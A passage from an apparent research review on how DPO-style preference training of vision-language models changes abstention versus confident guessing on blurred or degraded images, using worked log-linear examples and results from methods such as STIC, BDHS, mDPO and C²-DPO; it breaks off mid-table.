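*Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents STIC, a method that trains a model on its own descriptions of 6,000 unlabelled photographs. The preferred descriptions come from a detailed step-by-step prompt. The rejected description comes, with equal probability, from a prompt that invites the model to imagine objects or from a copy of the photograph with low resolution or altered colours. The algorithm doesn't filter the descriptions. In one published example, the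 preferred description describes a person skiing, while the one written from a low-resolution copy describes the person as "likely skiing or snowboarding". The hedge seems fair for a photograph too coarse to show which, but STIC trains the model against that description.

Amirloo and colleagues' own method, bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), cuts each sentence of the correct answer at a random point and has the model finish it with most of the image hidden. The next sentence starts again from the correct text. A model that has to continue "The total is" will probably supply a number. If the result is too similar to the correct answer, the process is repeated up to five times. After that, the model writes a reply without any of the correct text, so it could still abstain.

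The two methods from 2026 choose their negatives by score. For RemoteShield, Min and colleagues vary both the wording of each question and the cloud cover, and reject the lowest-scoring reply in the whole pool. Exact-match scoring gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, but on questions about quantity, near misses earn partial credit. If the true count is 10, an answer of 9 scores 0.74 and an answer of 7 scores 0.41. An abstention contains no count, so it would presumably score zero, below either wrong answer. The same presumably applies to questions about location, where any box that overlaps the right area earns partial credit.

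SCOPE, the text method from Sun and colleagues, keeps only questions where a misleading hint turns a correct answer into a wrong one. That left 1,393 of 5,000 questions for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B. The scorer marks a reply as wrong if it can't find a final answer, which would include most abstentions. But a separate filter removes malformed replies, and the paper does not discuss whether "I can't tell" would be marked wrong or removed.

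| Method | Source of the rejected reply | Could it be an abstention? | What the main evaluation measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Single words predicted from a noisy image, or errors added by GPT-4V | Only in fragments | Hallucination, general visual skills |
| BPO | Free reply from a noisy image, or inserted errors | Yes, with no filter described | Visual understanding, hallucinated objects |
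| SeVa | Free reply from a distorted image | Yes | General visual skills, hallucination |
| STIC | Free description from a corrupted image or a bad prompt | Yes, and one example is hedged | Seven visual question-answering tests |
| BDHS | Sentences completed with the image mostly hidden | Rarely, by design | Hallucination, helpfulness |
| RemoteShield | Lowest-scoring reply from clear and clouded images | Yes, and it would score low | Accuracy, stability under cloud and rewording |
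| SCOPE | Wrong answer after a misleading hint | Unclear | Accuracy with four kinds of context |

None of the seven papers reports how many of its negatives were abstentions, and none sets out to measure abstention after training. Some of their measures would penalize it. Several papers use POPE, a hallucination test that asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, so a model gains nothing by saying that it can't tell. Min and colleagues also measure how often a model gives the same answer to the clear and clouded versions of an image. A model that named the scene in the clear image but abstained under heavy cloud would score lower for inconsistency.

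### What rejecting an abstention does

In the absence of measurements, a simplified model shows what to expect. In a log-linear policy, each reply has a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and its probability depends on a weighted sum of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y')}}$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for two replies to the same input, so it cancels when DPO compares them. One step of training then changes the weights by

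$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is the bracketed quantity in the DPO loss, which starts at zero. Each weight moves in proportion to the feature's value in the preferred reply minus its value in the rejected one.

Suppose the policy has a feature that equals 1 if the reply abstains and 0 otherwise. When the preferred reply is "48.20" and the rejected one is "43.20", the feature is 0 for both, so its weight does not change. When the rejected reply is "I cannot read it", the preferred reply's value minus the rejected reply's is −1, so the weight falls. The weight rises only if the preferred reply abstains and the rejected one does not, which will be unusual when the preferred reply comes from the sharper photograph.

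Suppose the weight falls by 2, and the change applies in full to blurred receipts. The starting model abstained on 30% of them, so its odds of abstaining were 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The change multiplies those odds by $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, giving new odds of 0.058 and an abstention rate of 5.5%. If the ratio of correct to wrong totals stays the same, correct totals rise from 10% to 13.5% of replies and wrong ones from 60% to 81%. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the score on 100 receipts drops from −170 to about −230.

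A fall of 2 is not extreme. With $\beta=0.1$ and no other weight changing, it would lower the loss on such a pair only from 0.69 to 0.60, and the next step would still push 90% as hard as the first.

A developer who tested only sharp photographs probably wouldn't notice the drop in abstention either. If the model abstained on 0.5% of those before training, it would now abstain on 0.07%. DPO pushes the weight down no matter how rare the rejected reply already is, so training could greatly change the model's replies to other photographs while barely changing its replies to the ones used in training.

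The average push also depends on the starting model. Over many pairs, and before any filtering, the first step moves the abstention weight in proportion to

$$P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{sharp})-P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{blurred})$$

This value is about −0.3 for the receipts, zero for a model that never abstains, and −1 for a model that abstains on every blurred photograph and no sharp one. So the better a model already distinguishes readable inputs from unreadable ones, the more strongly this training discourages abstention. If SeVa's procedure were run on spatial questions like those in OneScene-Bench with the images missing, it would collect no abstentions from Qwen3-VL-32B and many from Gemma-4-31B. The early methods may have done little harm if the LLaVA models of 2024 seldom abstained on distorted images, but they could still harm a model that abstains more.

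Removing abstentions from the rejected replies would bring the push on this weight to zero or slightly above. BDHS nearly does this, but for a different reason. Amirloo and colleagues wanted the rejected reply to stay close to the correct one so that training would focus on the details that depend on the image.

### Does the change carry over to degraded inputs?

The calculation assumed that a weight learned on sharp photographs also applies to blurred ones. In the usual response contrast, the loss never evaluates the model on the degraded input, so its later behaviour on blurred receipts depends on how it generalises.

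If the model used a single feature for abstaining on any photograph, the whole change would carry over to blurred photographs. But the model might also have a separate feature for abstaining on blurred photographs. That feature is 0 for every reply to a sharp photograph, so training doesn't change its weight. Abstention on blurred receipts would fall from 30% to about 14% if half of the change carried over, and would stay at 30% if none did.

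Sun and colleagues provide evidence that such changes can spread to prompts unlike those used in training. As a comparison for SCOPE, they trained models only on prompts with misleading hints. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on such prompts rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but its accuracy on prompts with correct hints, which were not in the training set, fell from 78.5% to 56.4%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy with correct hints fell much less, from 98.1% to 95.4%. The scorer counts a missing answer as wrong, so some of Llama's lost accuracy could be abstention.

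Min and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. After ordinary supervised training on clear satellite images alone, one model's success at locating objects rose from 54.0% to 56.4% on clear images but fell from 49.4% to 46.3% on clouded images with reworded questions. Neither experiment measured abstention, so they show only that it is unreliable to assume that learning carries over fully between clean and damaged inputs.

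RemoteShield doesn't depend on generalisation, because it also trains on the clouded image. If the rejected reply is an abstention, the loss directly penalises abstaining on that image. The method raised accuracy on questions about clouded images from 58.3% to 86.7%. The clouds were meant to leave the content recognisable, so it is reasonable to aim for more accurate answers. But as Min and colleagues made the clouds thicker, the model's success at locating objects fell from 68.9% to 50.6%, and they don't report whether it ever declined to answer.

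POVID's published formula is the other exception. It scores the noise-induced reply on the noisy image, so the two denominators no longer cancel. On an image where the model abstains 30% of the time, rejecting a guess pushes the abstention weight up by 0.3, and rejecting an abstention pushes it down by 0.7. If the rejected replies were drawn at random from the model, the effects of 70 guesses and 30 abstentions would cancel exactly. But POVID uses the most probable word, so it would tend to penalise guesses where the model usually guesses, and remarks about pixels where it usually makes those. The released code scores the reply on the original image, so in practice POVID is an ordinary response contrast.

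### Where the lost probability goes

Training can change the probability of other replies even when both replies in a pair give a total. DPO rewards only a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies, so both can become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred reply's probability. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply increases the probability of "Yes".

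An invented example based on STIC's hedged caption shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a sharp receipt, with a feature for how definite each one is:

| Reply | Definiteness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps 48.20" (rejected) | 0 | 20% | 6% |
| "48.20" (preferred) | 1 | 60% | 49% |
| "Certainly 48.20" (in neither side) | 2 | 20% | 45% |

Training on the pair raises the weight on definiteness. If that weight rises by 1, the preferred reply's unnormalised score grows by a factor of 2.7 and the third reply's by a factor of 7.4. The loss falls because the preferred reply is now about eight times as likely as the rejected one, up from three times. But most of the gain goes to the third reply, which nobody chose and which is the most confident of the three.

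Razin and colleagues found that the danger of displacement is greatest when the model has similar internal representations of the two replies. This is a problem for response contrasts, because Zhu and colleagues favour negatives that are nearly right, and POVID and BDHS deliberately keep most of the correct answer's wording. Displacement can also undo refusals. In an experiment meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Those were safety refusals, so the figures don't measure how much a response contrast would reduce abstention on blurred images, but they show that the effect can be large.

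Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related problem called the squeezing effect. A language model writes word by word, and once the two replies have diverged, training lowers the probability of the rejected reply's later words in a context that the preferred reply never reaches. If the rejected reply has probability $\pi_l$ there, a step of size $\eta$ that makes it less likely changes the raw scores by

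$$\Delta z_l=-\eta(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_j=\eta\,\pi_j\quad\text{for every other reply } j$$

The most likely alternative gets the largest boost. Suppose that after the words "The total is", a model gives 80% to "48.20", 15% to "46.20", 4% to "45.20" and 1% to the rejected "43.20", and treat each total as a single word. With $\eta=2$, the probabilities become about 94%, 5%, 1% and nearly 0%. The rejected total lost only about one percentage point, but the leading one gained 14, mostly from "46.20".

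Sharpening the model's output distribution helps on a clear receipt, because the total the model finds most likely is correct. On a blurred receipt, sharpening that applies to all inputs would strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose the model answers 70% of the time, always starting with "The", and abstains 30% of the time, always starting with "I". Doubling the log-odds between those two first words would raise answers to 84% and lower abstentions to 16%. A model that started at 70% abstention would instead end up abstaining 84% of the time.

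To prevent displacement, STIC adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply, and RemoteShield uses a similar term with a small weight. These terms help keep "48.20" likely on the sharp photograph, but they don't do the same for abstention on a blurred one, because none of the preferred replies abstains.

### The case that it teaches caution

The same mathematics also suggests that this training could teach abstention. Most of the rejected replies in the receipt example are wrong totals, which the model guessed from what receipts usually contain. Rejecting enough of them might make the model less likely to supply details it can't see. It would then be more likely to abstain on a blurred receipt, where most of its other possible answers rely on such details.

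Suppose we add a feature for giving a total that the image doesn't support, and that on blurred receipts it applies only to the wrong totals. Pairs that reject wrong totals lower this feature's weight, and pairs that reject abstentions lower the other feature's weight.

| Change carried over to blurred receipts | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| "Abstains" falls by 2 | 13.5% | 81% | 5.5% |
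| "Unsupported total" falls by 2 | 21% | 17% | 62% |
| "Unsupported total" falls by 2, "abstains" by 1 | 34% | 28% | 38% |

The last row uses the example's mix of negatives, with 60 wrong totals to 30 abstentions. Abstention rises slightly, even though a third of the pairs penalise it. So the effect depends on how well the model generalises from each kind of pair, as well as on whether the negatives include abstentions.

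The lesson about wrong totals may carry over less well to unreadable photographs. On a sharp photograph, "43.20" contradicts digits that the model can see, so the model could learn just to avoid contradicting visible digits. That would give it no reason to hold back when no digits are visible. "I cannot read it" is the same sentence whatever the photograph looks like, so a lesson against it could carry over more easily. This is only an argument about which features a model is likely to use, and a model might well learn the broader lesson instead.

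POVID offers some support for the hopeful view on intact images. With noise-induced negatives alone, the share of image descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 66.8% to 50.4%. The POPE score fell slightly, from 85.9 to 85.2, although the POVID paper says this kind of training helped on every benchmark. Amirloo and colleagues trained a newer LLaVA model on GPT-4V's errors. When they added POVID's noise procedure, the score on their corrected hallucination test fell from 2.93 to 2.64, where higher is better.

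A model may also invent fewer objects because it says less. Amirloo and colleagues make this point and track the share of objects known to be in a picture that the model mentions. BDHS raised that share from 68% to 76%, while the hallucination score barely moved, from 2.75 to 2.71. A version that generated negatives during training raised the score to 2.99, with the share at 74%. Both models became more forthcoming. The researchers also trained the same model on 5,000 examples from RLHF-V, a dataset that uses human corrections of a model's mistakes rather than degraded images. The hallucination score rose to 3.35 and the share of objects mentioned fell to 65%, which looks more like caution.

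One comparison in Amirloo and colleagues' results comes close to testing the effect of rejected abstentions. They ran BDHS with two kinds of damage, hiding most of the image or adding noise to it, and kept the correct answers and the sentence-completion procedure the same. The replies to noisy images tended to mention blur, and those to hidden images tended to name a wrong object. Training on the noisy version gave a hallucination score of 2.48, compared with 2.71 for the hidden version and 2.75 before training. A model that learns not to mention blur might be expected to invent more, so the lower score for the noisy version fits the derivation. But remarks about blur may also be poor negatives because they are easy to tell from the correct answer. The test also used intact images.

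A cleaner experiment would start with a model that often abstains on blurred receipts and train two copies of it. The first copy's training data would keep the pairs that reject abstentions, and the second's would replace them with pairs that reject wrong totals. Testing both copies on new blurred receipts would show the effect of rejecting abstentions. Comparing the second copy with the original model would show whether rejecting wrong totals teaches caution by itself.

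## Does penalising the same answer on a degraded input teach abstention?

An input contrast avoids the main problem with response contrasts, because its rejected side never contains an abstention. Both sides contain the same correct answer, "48.20", and training makes that answer more likely on the sharp receipt than on the blurred one. A model trained this way should learn to stop giving the correct total when it can't see that total. But the loss doesn't specify whether the model should reply to the blurred receipt with another total or with "I cannot read it".

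### Training that ignored the pictures

The design grew out of an experiment with Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open vision-language model. Wang and colleagues trained it with ordinary DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed from the data. The second model did about as well as the first, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about photographs that GPT-4 grades for quality and hallucination. The first model had apparently learned very little from the images during DPO. One reply in a pair may look better than the other whatever the image shows, and a model can lower the loss by learning only that difference.

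Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to ordinary DPO. One is the input contrast, with a random crop of less than 20% of the original as the degraded image. The other, which they call a reward anchor, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(x,y_w)-\delta\big)$$

with $\delta=0$ by default. It falls as the good reply to the full image becomes likelier than it was under the reference model, which guards against the likelihood displacement described in the previous section. Suppose training leaves "48.20" unchanged on the sharp receipt and cuts it from 10% to 1% on the blurred one. With $\beta=0.1$, the input contrast falls from 0.69 to 0.58, and the anchor stays at 0.69.

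The results on Bunny were much better than DPO's. In AMBER, the second benchmark in the table, the model describes about 1,000 images, and the objects it mentions are checked.

| Bunny-v1.0-3B | Hallucination rate, MMHalBench | Descriptions with a hallucination, AMBER | Objects covered, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |

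Most of the gain came from the input contrast. Without it, the MMHalBench rate went back up to 53%, compared with 48% without the anchor. In *LPOI*, Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) retrained mDPO on three other models and mostly confirmed its advantage over DPO. The exception was Idefics2-8B on Object HalBench, which measures the share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the picture. mDPO raised that model's already low rate from 6.3% to 7.3%.

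The last column of the table shows that the trained model mentions fewer of the objects in each picture, which could be a sign of caution. But mDPO doesn't always work by making a model say less. When Wang and colleagues used it to train LLaVA-v1.5-7B, hallucinated descriptions fell from 34.7% to 24.5% while coverage went from 51.8% to 52.4%.

### What takes the place of the penalised answer?

The input contrast can fall because the good answer becomes more likely on the sharp receipt or less likely on the blurred one. With short answers, most of the change has to happen on the blurred receipt, because there is little room to improve on the sharp one. If the model already reads the sharp receipt correctly 95% of the time, perfect reading would add only 0.05 to the answer's log-probability, while cutting the answer from 10% to 1% on the blurred receipt lowers its log-probability by 2.3.

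Suppose training removes the right total, which made up 10% of replies to blurred receipts, and leaves the other replies in the same proportion. Abstentions then rise from 30% to 33% of replies, and wrong totals rise from 60% to 67%. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the model's score on 100 blurred receipts falls from −170 to −200.

Real updates change the proportions. The most likely alternative gains most, as with the squeezing effect in the previous section. If one misreading accounts for the whole 60%, a step of size 2 raises it to 78% and lowers abstention to 21%. If the 60% is split equally between six misreadings, "I cannot read it" is the most likely single reply, and the same step raises abstention to 42%.

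Abstention increases most when the right answer is easy to guess. At the café where eight out of ten receipts are for 4.50, a model might answer "4.50" for 80% of blurred receipts, give another total for 10% and abstain on 10%. If the receipt in the training pair is for 4.50, removing that answer and rescaling the rest raises abstention to 50%.

| Blurred receipt | Right, wrong, abstains: before | After |
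|---|---|---|
| Running example, rescaled | 10%, 60%, 30% | 0%, 67%, 33% |
| One step, a single favourite misreading | 10%, 60%, 30% | 1%, 78%, 21% |
| One step, six equal misreadings | 10%, 60%, 30% | 1%, 57%, 42% |
| Guessable total, rescaled | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0%, 50%, 50% |

In the café case, training penalises a correct guess because the blurred photograph doesn't support it. This is the stricter standard from the discussion of the black photograph, but the input contrast applies it only to the correct answer, "48.20". The photograph doesn't support the wrong answer "43.20" any better, but training doesn't penalise it.

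These figures describe a single receipt, and training uses thousands with different totals. What carries over to new receipts is whatever the pairs have in common. In the log-linear model from the previous section, the first step of an input contrast moves a shared weight on abstaining in proportion to

$$P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{blurred})-P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{sharp})$$

This is the expression for the response contrast with its sign reversed. It is about +0.3 for the running example, so the response contrast discouraged abstention but the input contrast encourages it. It does so because raising this weight lowers the probability of "48.20" more on blurred receipts, where the model often abstains, than on sharp ones, where it almost never does.

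This is the best argument that input contrasts teach abstention, but it has two limits. First, the same step also strengthens any other habit that is more common on blurred receipts than on sharp ones, such as falling back on one popular total. Second, a model that never abstains has no abstentions for the training to strengthen, so making one answer less likely can only make other answers more likely. This would apply to Qwen3-VL-32B, which never refused when OneScene-Bench removed the images.

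The input contrast is usually trained alongside an ordinary DPO term, which could cancel its initial effect on abstention. This would happen if the two terms had equal weight and the ordinary pairs were response contrasts built from the same blurred receipts. mDPO's pairs came from an existing preference dataset, so this cancellation may not apply to it.

### The normalising terms

The input contrast also has a flaw in its derivation. DPO starts from the assumption that each reply has a reward,

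$$r(x,y)=\beta\,g(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising term that nobody can compute in practice, because it sums over every possible reply. It cancels in a response contrast, where both replies answer the same input, but an input contrast has two different inputs and leaves a term $\beta\log\big(Z(x)/Z(x')\big)$. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods drop this term. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a biased stand-in for the proper objective, with an error that differs from one training example to the next.

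$Z(x)$ is large when the reference model's replies to an input tend to earn high rewards. It should therefore be larger for the sharp receipt than for the blurred one, which makes the missing term positive. Part of the difference in reward would then come from the photographs themselves, and the usual loss pushes "48.20" down on the blurred receipt harder than the theory requires. This doesn't undo mDPO's measured gains, but it means the loss lacks the usual justification as a model of someone's preferences. It is also unclear what preference the pair records, since users don't choose between the same answer to two different photographs.

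Both papers repair the derivation by comparing two replies to one input. Deng and colleagues put both images in the same prompt and tell the model which one to answer about. Liu and colleagues find a similar image and give it its own preferred answer. Each answer then serves as the rejected reply for the other image. Both papers use readable images, but the same formula would work with a sharp receipt and a blurred one. If the preferred reply to the blurred receipt were "I cannot read it", the loss would favour "48.20" over the abstention on the sharp photograph and the reverse on the blurred one, which gives the two kinds of abstention pair. Making the derivation rigorous requires the developer to decide what the model should say about the second image, a decision the ordinary input contrast lets them avoid.

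### Which degraded images work best?

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, combine an input contrast with finer-grained DPO terms that give extra weight to the phrases and words that differ between two replies. They make the degraded image by gradually adding noise over 500 steps. They suggest that fewer steps leave the copy too similar to the original for the preference to be clear, and that more steps make it so easy to distinguish that the model learns little from it.

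PEA-DPO, by Feng and colleagues, tries 30 random masks, each covering 9% of the image, and keeps the most damaging one. Both columns give the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination. The two papers use different models and benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Degraded image | CHiP, Object HalBench | PEA-DPO, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual noise | 4.9% | – |
| Most damaging 9% mask | – | 10.3% |
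| Random crop | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Rotation by 10–80 degrees | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| All black | 9.4% | 12.3% |
| Unrelated image | 10.9% | – |
| Random blocks covering 30% | – | 14.1% |

A well-chosen mask covering 9% of the image did better than random blocks covering more than three times as much, so which part of the image is masked matters more than how much. CHiP's result without the input contrast was 9.2%, so using a black image was no better than leaving the contrast out, and using an unrelated image was somewhat worse. Feng and colleagues found the black image more useful, and on MMHalBench it came second to their own masks.

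For teaching abstention, the images that reduced hallucination most are riskier than black ones, because the answer may still be visible. A person might still read the total on a receipt through moderate noise. A 9% mask might cover the shop's logo and leave the total visible, since Feng and colleagues choose masks by their effect on the image's overall content, without considering the question. Penalising "48.20" on such a receipt would discourage the model from giving an answer it could read, and if it abstained instead, the abstention would be false.

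The method of Pesaran zadeh and colleagues handles this risk better. They cover an object mentioned in the question or answer, when they can find one, and check that another model answers incorrectly once it is covered. If that model still answers correctly, they cover a different object. They then make a series of up to five images, each hiding more of the object, and train the model to make the good answer less likely at each stage. On a receipt, "48.20" would lose probability as the digits vanished one by one. A model's confidence should fall in this way, but the loss includes no preferred reply to replace the answer, even for the last image, where the total is fully covered.

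PEA-DPO shows how far such a loss can lower an answer's probability without specifying what should replace it. Its final version drops the reference model and compares the good reply's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) on the full and masked images. The loss keeps pushing until this average is 4.5 higher on the full image. Since $e^{4.5}$ is about 90, the reply's typical token must then be 90 times as likely on the full image. No probability can exceed 1, so the typical token's probability on the masked image must fall to about 1% or less. The input contrast has a weight of only 0.2 in the overall loss, and training may never reach that target. If it did, the correct three-token total would have a probability of roughly one in a million on the masked receipt, and the model could still give a wrong total instead.

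### Contextual preference gain

C²-DPO, the method Ko and colleagues use to reward a stronger preference when a helpful caption is present, combines the two kinds of contrast. It begins with the margin by which training has come to favour the good reply over the bad one on a given input:

$$\Delta(x)=\beta\,g(x,y_w)-\beta\,g(x,y_l)$$

Contextual preference gain is the difference between the margin on the full input and the margin on the degraded one:

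$$\text{CPG}(x,x')=\Delta(x)-\Delta(x')$$

The full input here contains an image, a question and an accurate caption, and the degraded input lacks the caption. Suppose training has multiplied the odds of "48.20" over "43.20" by 20 with the caption and by 5 without it. With $\beta=0.1$, the margins are 0.30 and 0.16, so the gain is 0.14. Each margin compares two replies to the same input, so the normalising terms cancel and the problem in mDPO's derivation does not arise.

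Ko and colleagues found a strong negative correlation across models between this gain and hallucination rate, on both Object HalBench and AMBER. They also measured the gain on 2,000 training examples after ordinary DPO and two of its variants. In all three cases the gains clustered around zero, so the models' preferences hardly depended on whether the caption was there. This resembles what Wang and colleagues found when they removed the images.

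The C²-DPO loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta(x)\big)-\lambda_c\log\sigma\big(\text{CPG}(x,x')\big)-\lambda_u\log\sigma\big(\Delta(x')\big)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the full input. The second, which Ko and colleagues call calibration, increases the gain. But a model could also increase the gain by getting worse without the caption, so the last term applies DPO to the degraded input to keep the good reply ahead there too. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are between 0.3 and 0.5.

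An experiment with the terms removed shows that the combination matters. The figures are again the percentages of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination.

| Terms in the loss | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with the caption | 14.9% | 17.5% |
| The same, plus calibration | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus DPO without the caption | 15.9% | 22.5% |
| All three | 13.8% | 16.1% |

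Calibration alone didn't help, even though it targets the gain directly, so the correlation doesn't show that every way of raising the gain reduces hallucination. Using all three terms together brought a modest improvement on AMBER and a larger relative one on Object HalBench, where the smaller model's hallucination rate fell from 2.5% to 1.6%.

The last term is the main concern for abstention. It is sound in Ko and colleagues' main experiments because the model still has the image when the caption is removed. A model that can see a receipt should prefer the right total with or without a caption.

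If the degraded input were a blurred receipt with no caption, the same term would train the model to prefer "48.20" to "43.20" when nothing in the photograph favours either. Many such pairs couldn't teach the model to find the right total, because the evidence isn't in the photographs, but they could teach it to state a total, because every preferred reply does. If the rejected reply were "I cannot read it", the term would directly penalise abstaining on an unreadable photograph.

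Ko and colleagues tried removing the image or adding noise to it while keeping the caption. On Object HalBench these versions did about as well as the original method. On AMBER they gave 18.2% and 18.1%, slightly worse than the 17.5% from DPO with the caption. The researchers' explanation is that damaging the image removes the main evidence the replies should be based on. The caption still supplied some evidence, so these tests were less extreme than an unreadable receipt. A version for text-only models removed the whole question, and its last term still favoured the good answer over the bad one. With no question to answer, that term can teach only what good answers generally look like. This version raised the model's win rate on an instruction-following test from 27.4% to 29.7%, but the test had nothing to do with missing evidence.

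Dropping the last term wouldn't be a good solution, since the method lost its advantage without it. When the input no longer contains the answer, the preferred reply in that term should be an abstention instead.

### Fewer false details or more abstentions?

Object HalBench, MMHalBench and the AMBER description task all use intact images, so they measure false details, not abstention. A model could stop inventing objects in these images and still answer "4.50" when shown a black square.

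Lower coverage doesn't show that a model has learned to abstain. CHiP lowered coverage from 61.0% to 57.8% on LLaVA-1.6, and PEA-DPO lowered it from 51.0% to 46.7% on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a slightly conservative strategy of avoiding uncertain claims, which is plausible. Their model wasn't just saying less, they argue, because it still mentioned about as many real objects as one strong rival method and more than another. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues add that a model can raise its coverage just by mentioning more things, some of them wrong. But leaving a doubtful object out of a description is different from declining to answer a direct question. Someone who asks for the total on a receipt needs either the total or a warning that the model couldn't read it.

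The result closest to abstention comes from MMHalBench's false-premise questions, such as asking about the colour of a dog when the photograph has no dog. On a scale of zero to six, Bunny scored 0.83 on these before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The improvement is large, but it probably rests on about a dozen questions, since the benchmark has 96 in eight categories. These questions also test whether a model can use a clear picture to correct a question, whereas with an unreadable picture it has to notice that the evidence is missing. Direct tests on blank and wrong images are less encouraging. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) found that contrasting images without including examples of abstention in training leaves the mirage rate high.

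## What happens when a model is trained on answers that needed information it lacks?

Unlike an input contrast, a privileged-answer target specifies what the model should reply to a blurred receipt. The model receives the blurred photograph and learns to reproduce "The total is 48.20", which a person or a better-informed copy of the model wrote from the sharp version. Of the four designs, this one has the most direct route to confident guessing.

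### What the model can copy

A language model learns a reply word by word, and some words are easier to copy than others. Suppose the teacher, which has the sharp photographs, starts its reply with "The" 99.5% of the time and with "I", as in "I cannot read it", the other 0.5%. This is the same for every receipt, so the student can learn it without reading anything. The total itself differs from receipt to receipt. If the blur makes many receipts look alike, the student has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. Under the usual imitation loss, the best set is the teacher's average:

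$$q(v\mid x')=\mathbb{E}\big[p_T(v\mid x)\,\big|\,x'\big]$$

Here $v$ is a possible next word, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for it, and the average is over all the sharp photographs $x$ that could have produced the blurred photograph $x'$. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) cites a separate analysis that also found that students learn an average of this kind and lack the information they need at test time.

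So the student learns to begin its answer as a model that can read the receipt would, and then fills in a common total. In the running example, abstentions on blurred receipts would fall from 30% to 0.5%. If the ratio of correct to incorrect totals stayed the same, correct totals would rise from 10% to 14% and incorrect totals from 60% to 85%. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the score on 100 receipts would drop from −170 to about −240.

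The imitation loss is a logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, so the student's probabilities for the different totals could still become accurate. A total with a 14% chance of being right would get a probability of about 14%, and a developer could set a threshold on that number. But the user sees only the answer, "The total is 43.20", without its probability.

### The older argument about facts

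John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about factual knowledge in a 2023 talk. He said that when people write training answers using facts the model hasn't learned, imitating those answers teaches it to state things it has no grounds for. It learns to withhold knowledge if they write "I don't know" where it has learned the answer. The people writing the answers can't easily tell which facts the model has learned.

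Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of this argument by varying the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. They then asked it questions without any reference text. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what it already knew, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. The harm therefore depends on how thoroughly the model learns the unsupported answers, so it may not show up in a short training run.

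Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. That suggests changing those training answers to "I don't know" as a remedy. For blurred photographs of receipts, the target "48.20" would become "I cannot read it", so the model would be trained to abstain. Later work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that learning new facts also made models more likely to give the learned answers in unrelated contexts.

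A missing fact differs somewhat from missing evidence. A model can memorise a fact and use it correctly later, but memorising that one blurred photograph showed 48.20 doesn't help it read the next blurred photograph.

### A teacher that has the solution

The most detailed recent evidence comes from mathematics, where Kim and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a student copy of a model learns from a teacher copy that has seen the solution. The loss compares their probabilities for each next word of the student's attempt $y$ at a problem $x$, where $c$ is the teacher's extra information:

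$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to word $t$, and training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. The method is called on-policy because the student writes the attempts itself. It appeals to developers because they get feedback on every word without paying for a larger teacher.

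Kim and colleagues first measured how extra information changes the way a model writes. They took 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, solved between an eighth and half of the time, and gave the model four levels of help with them. They counted its uses of ten words that often mark uncertainty: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column divides these counts by the average length in tokens.

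| Extra information | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
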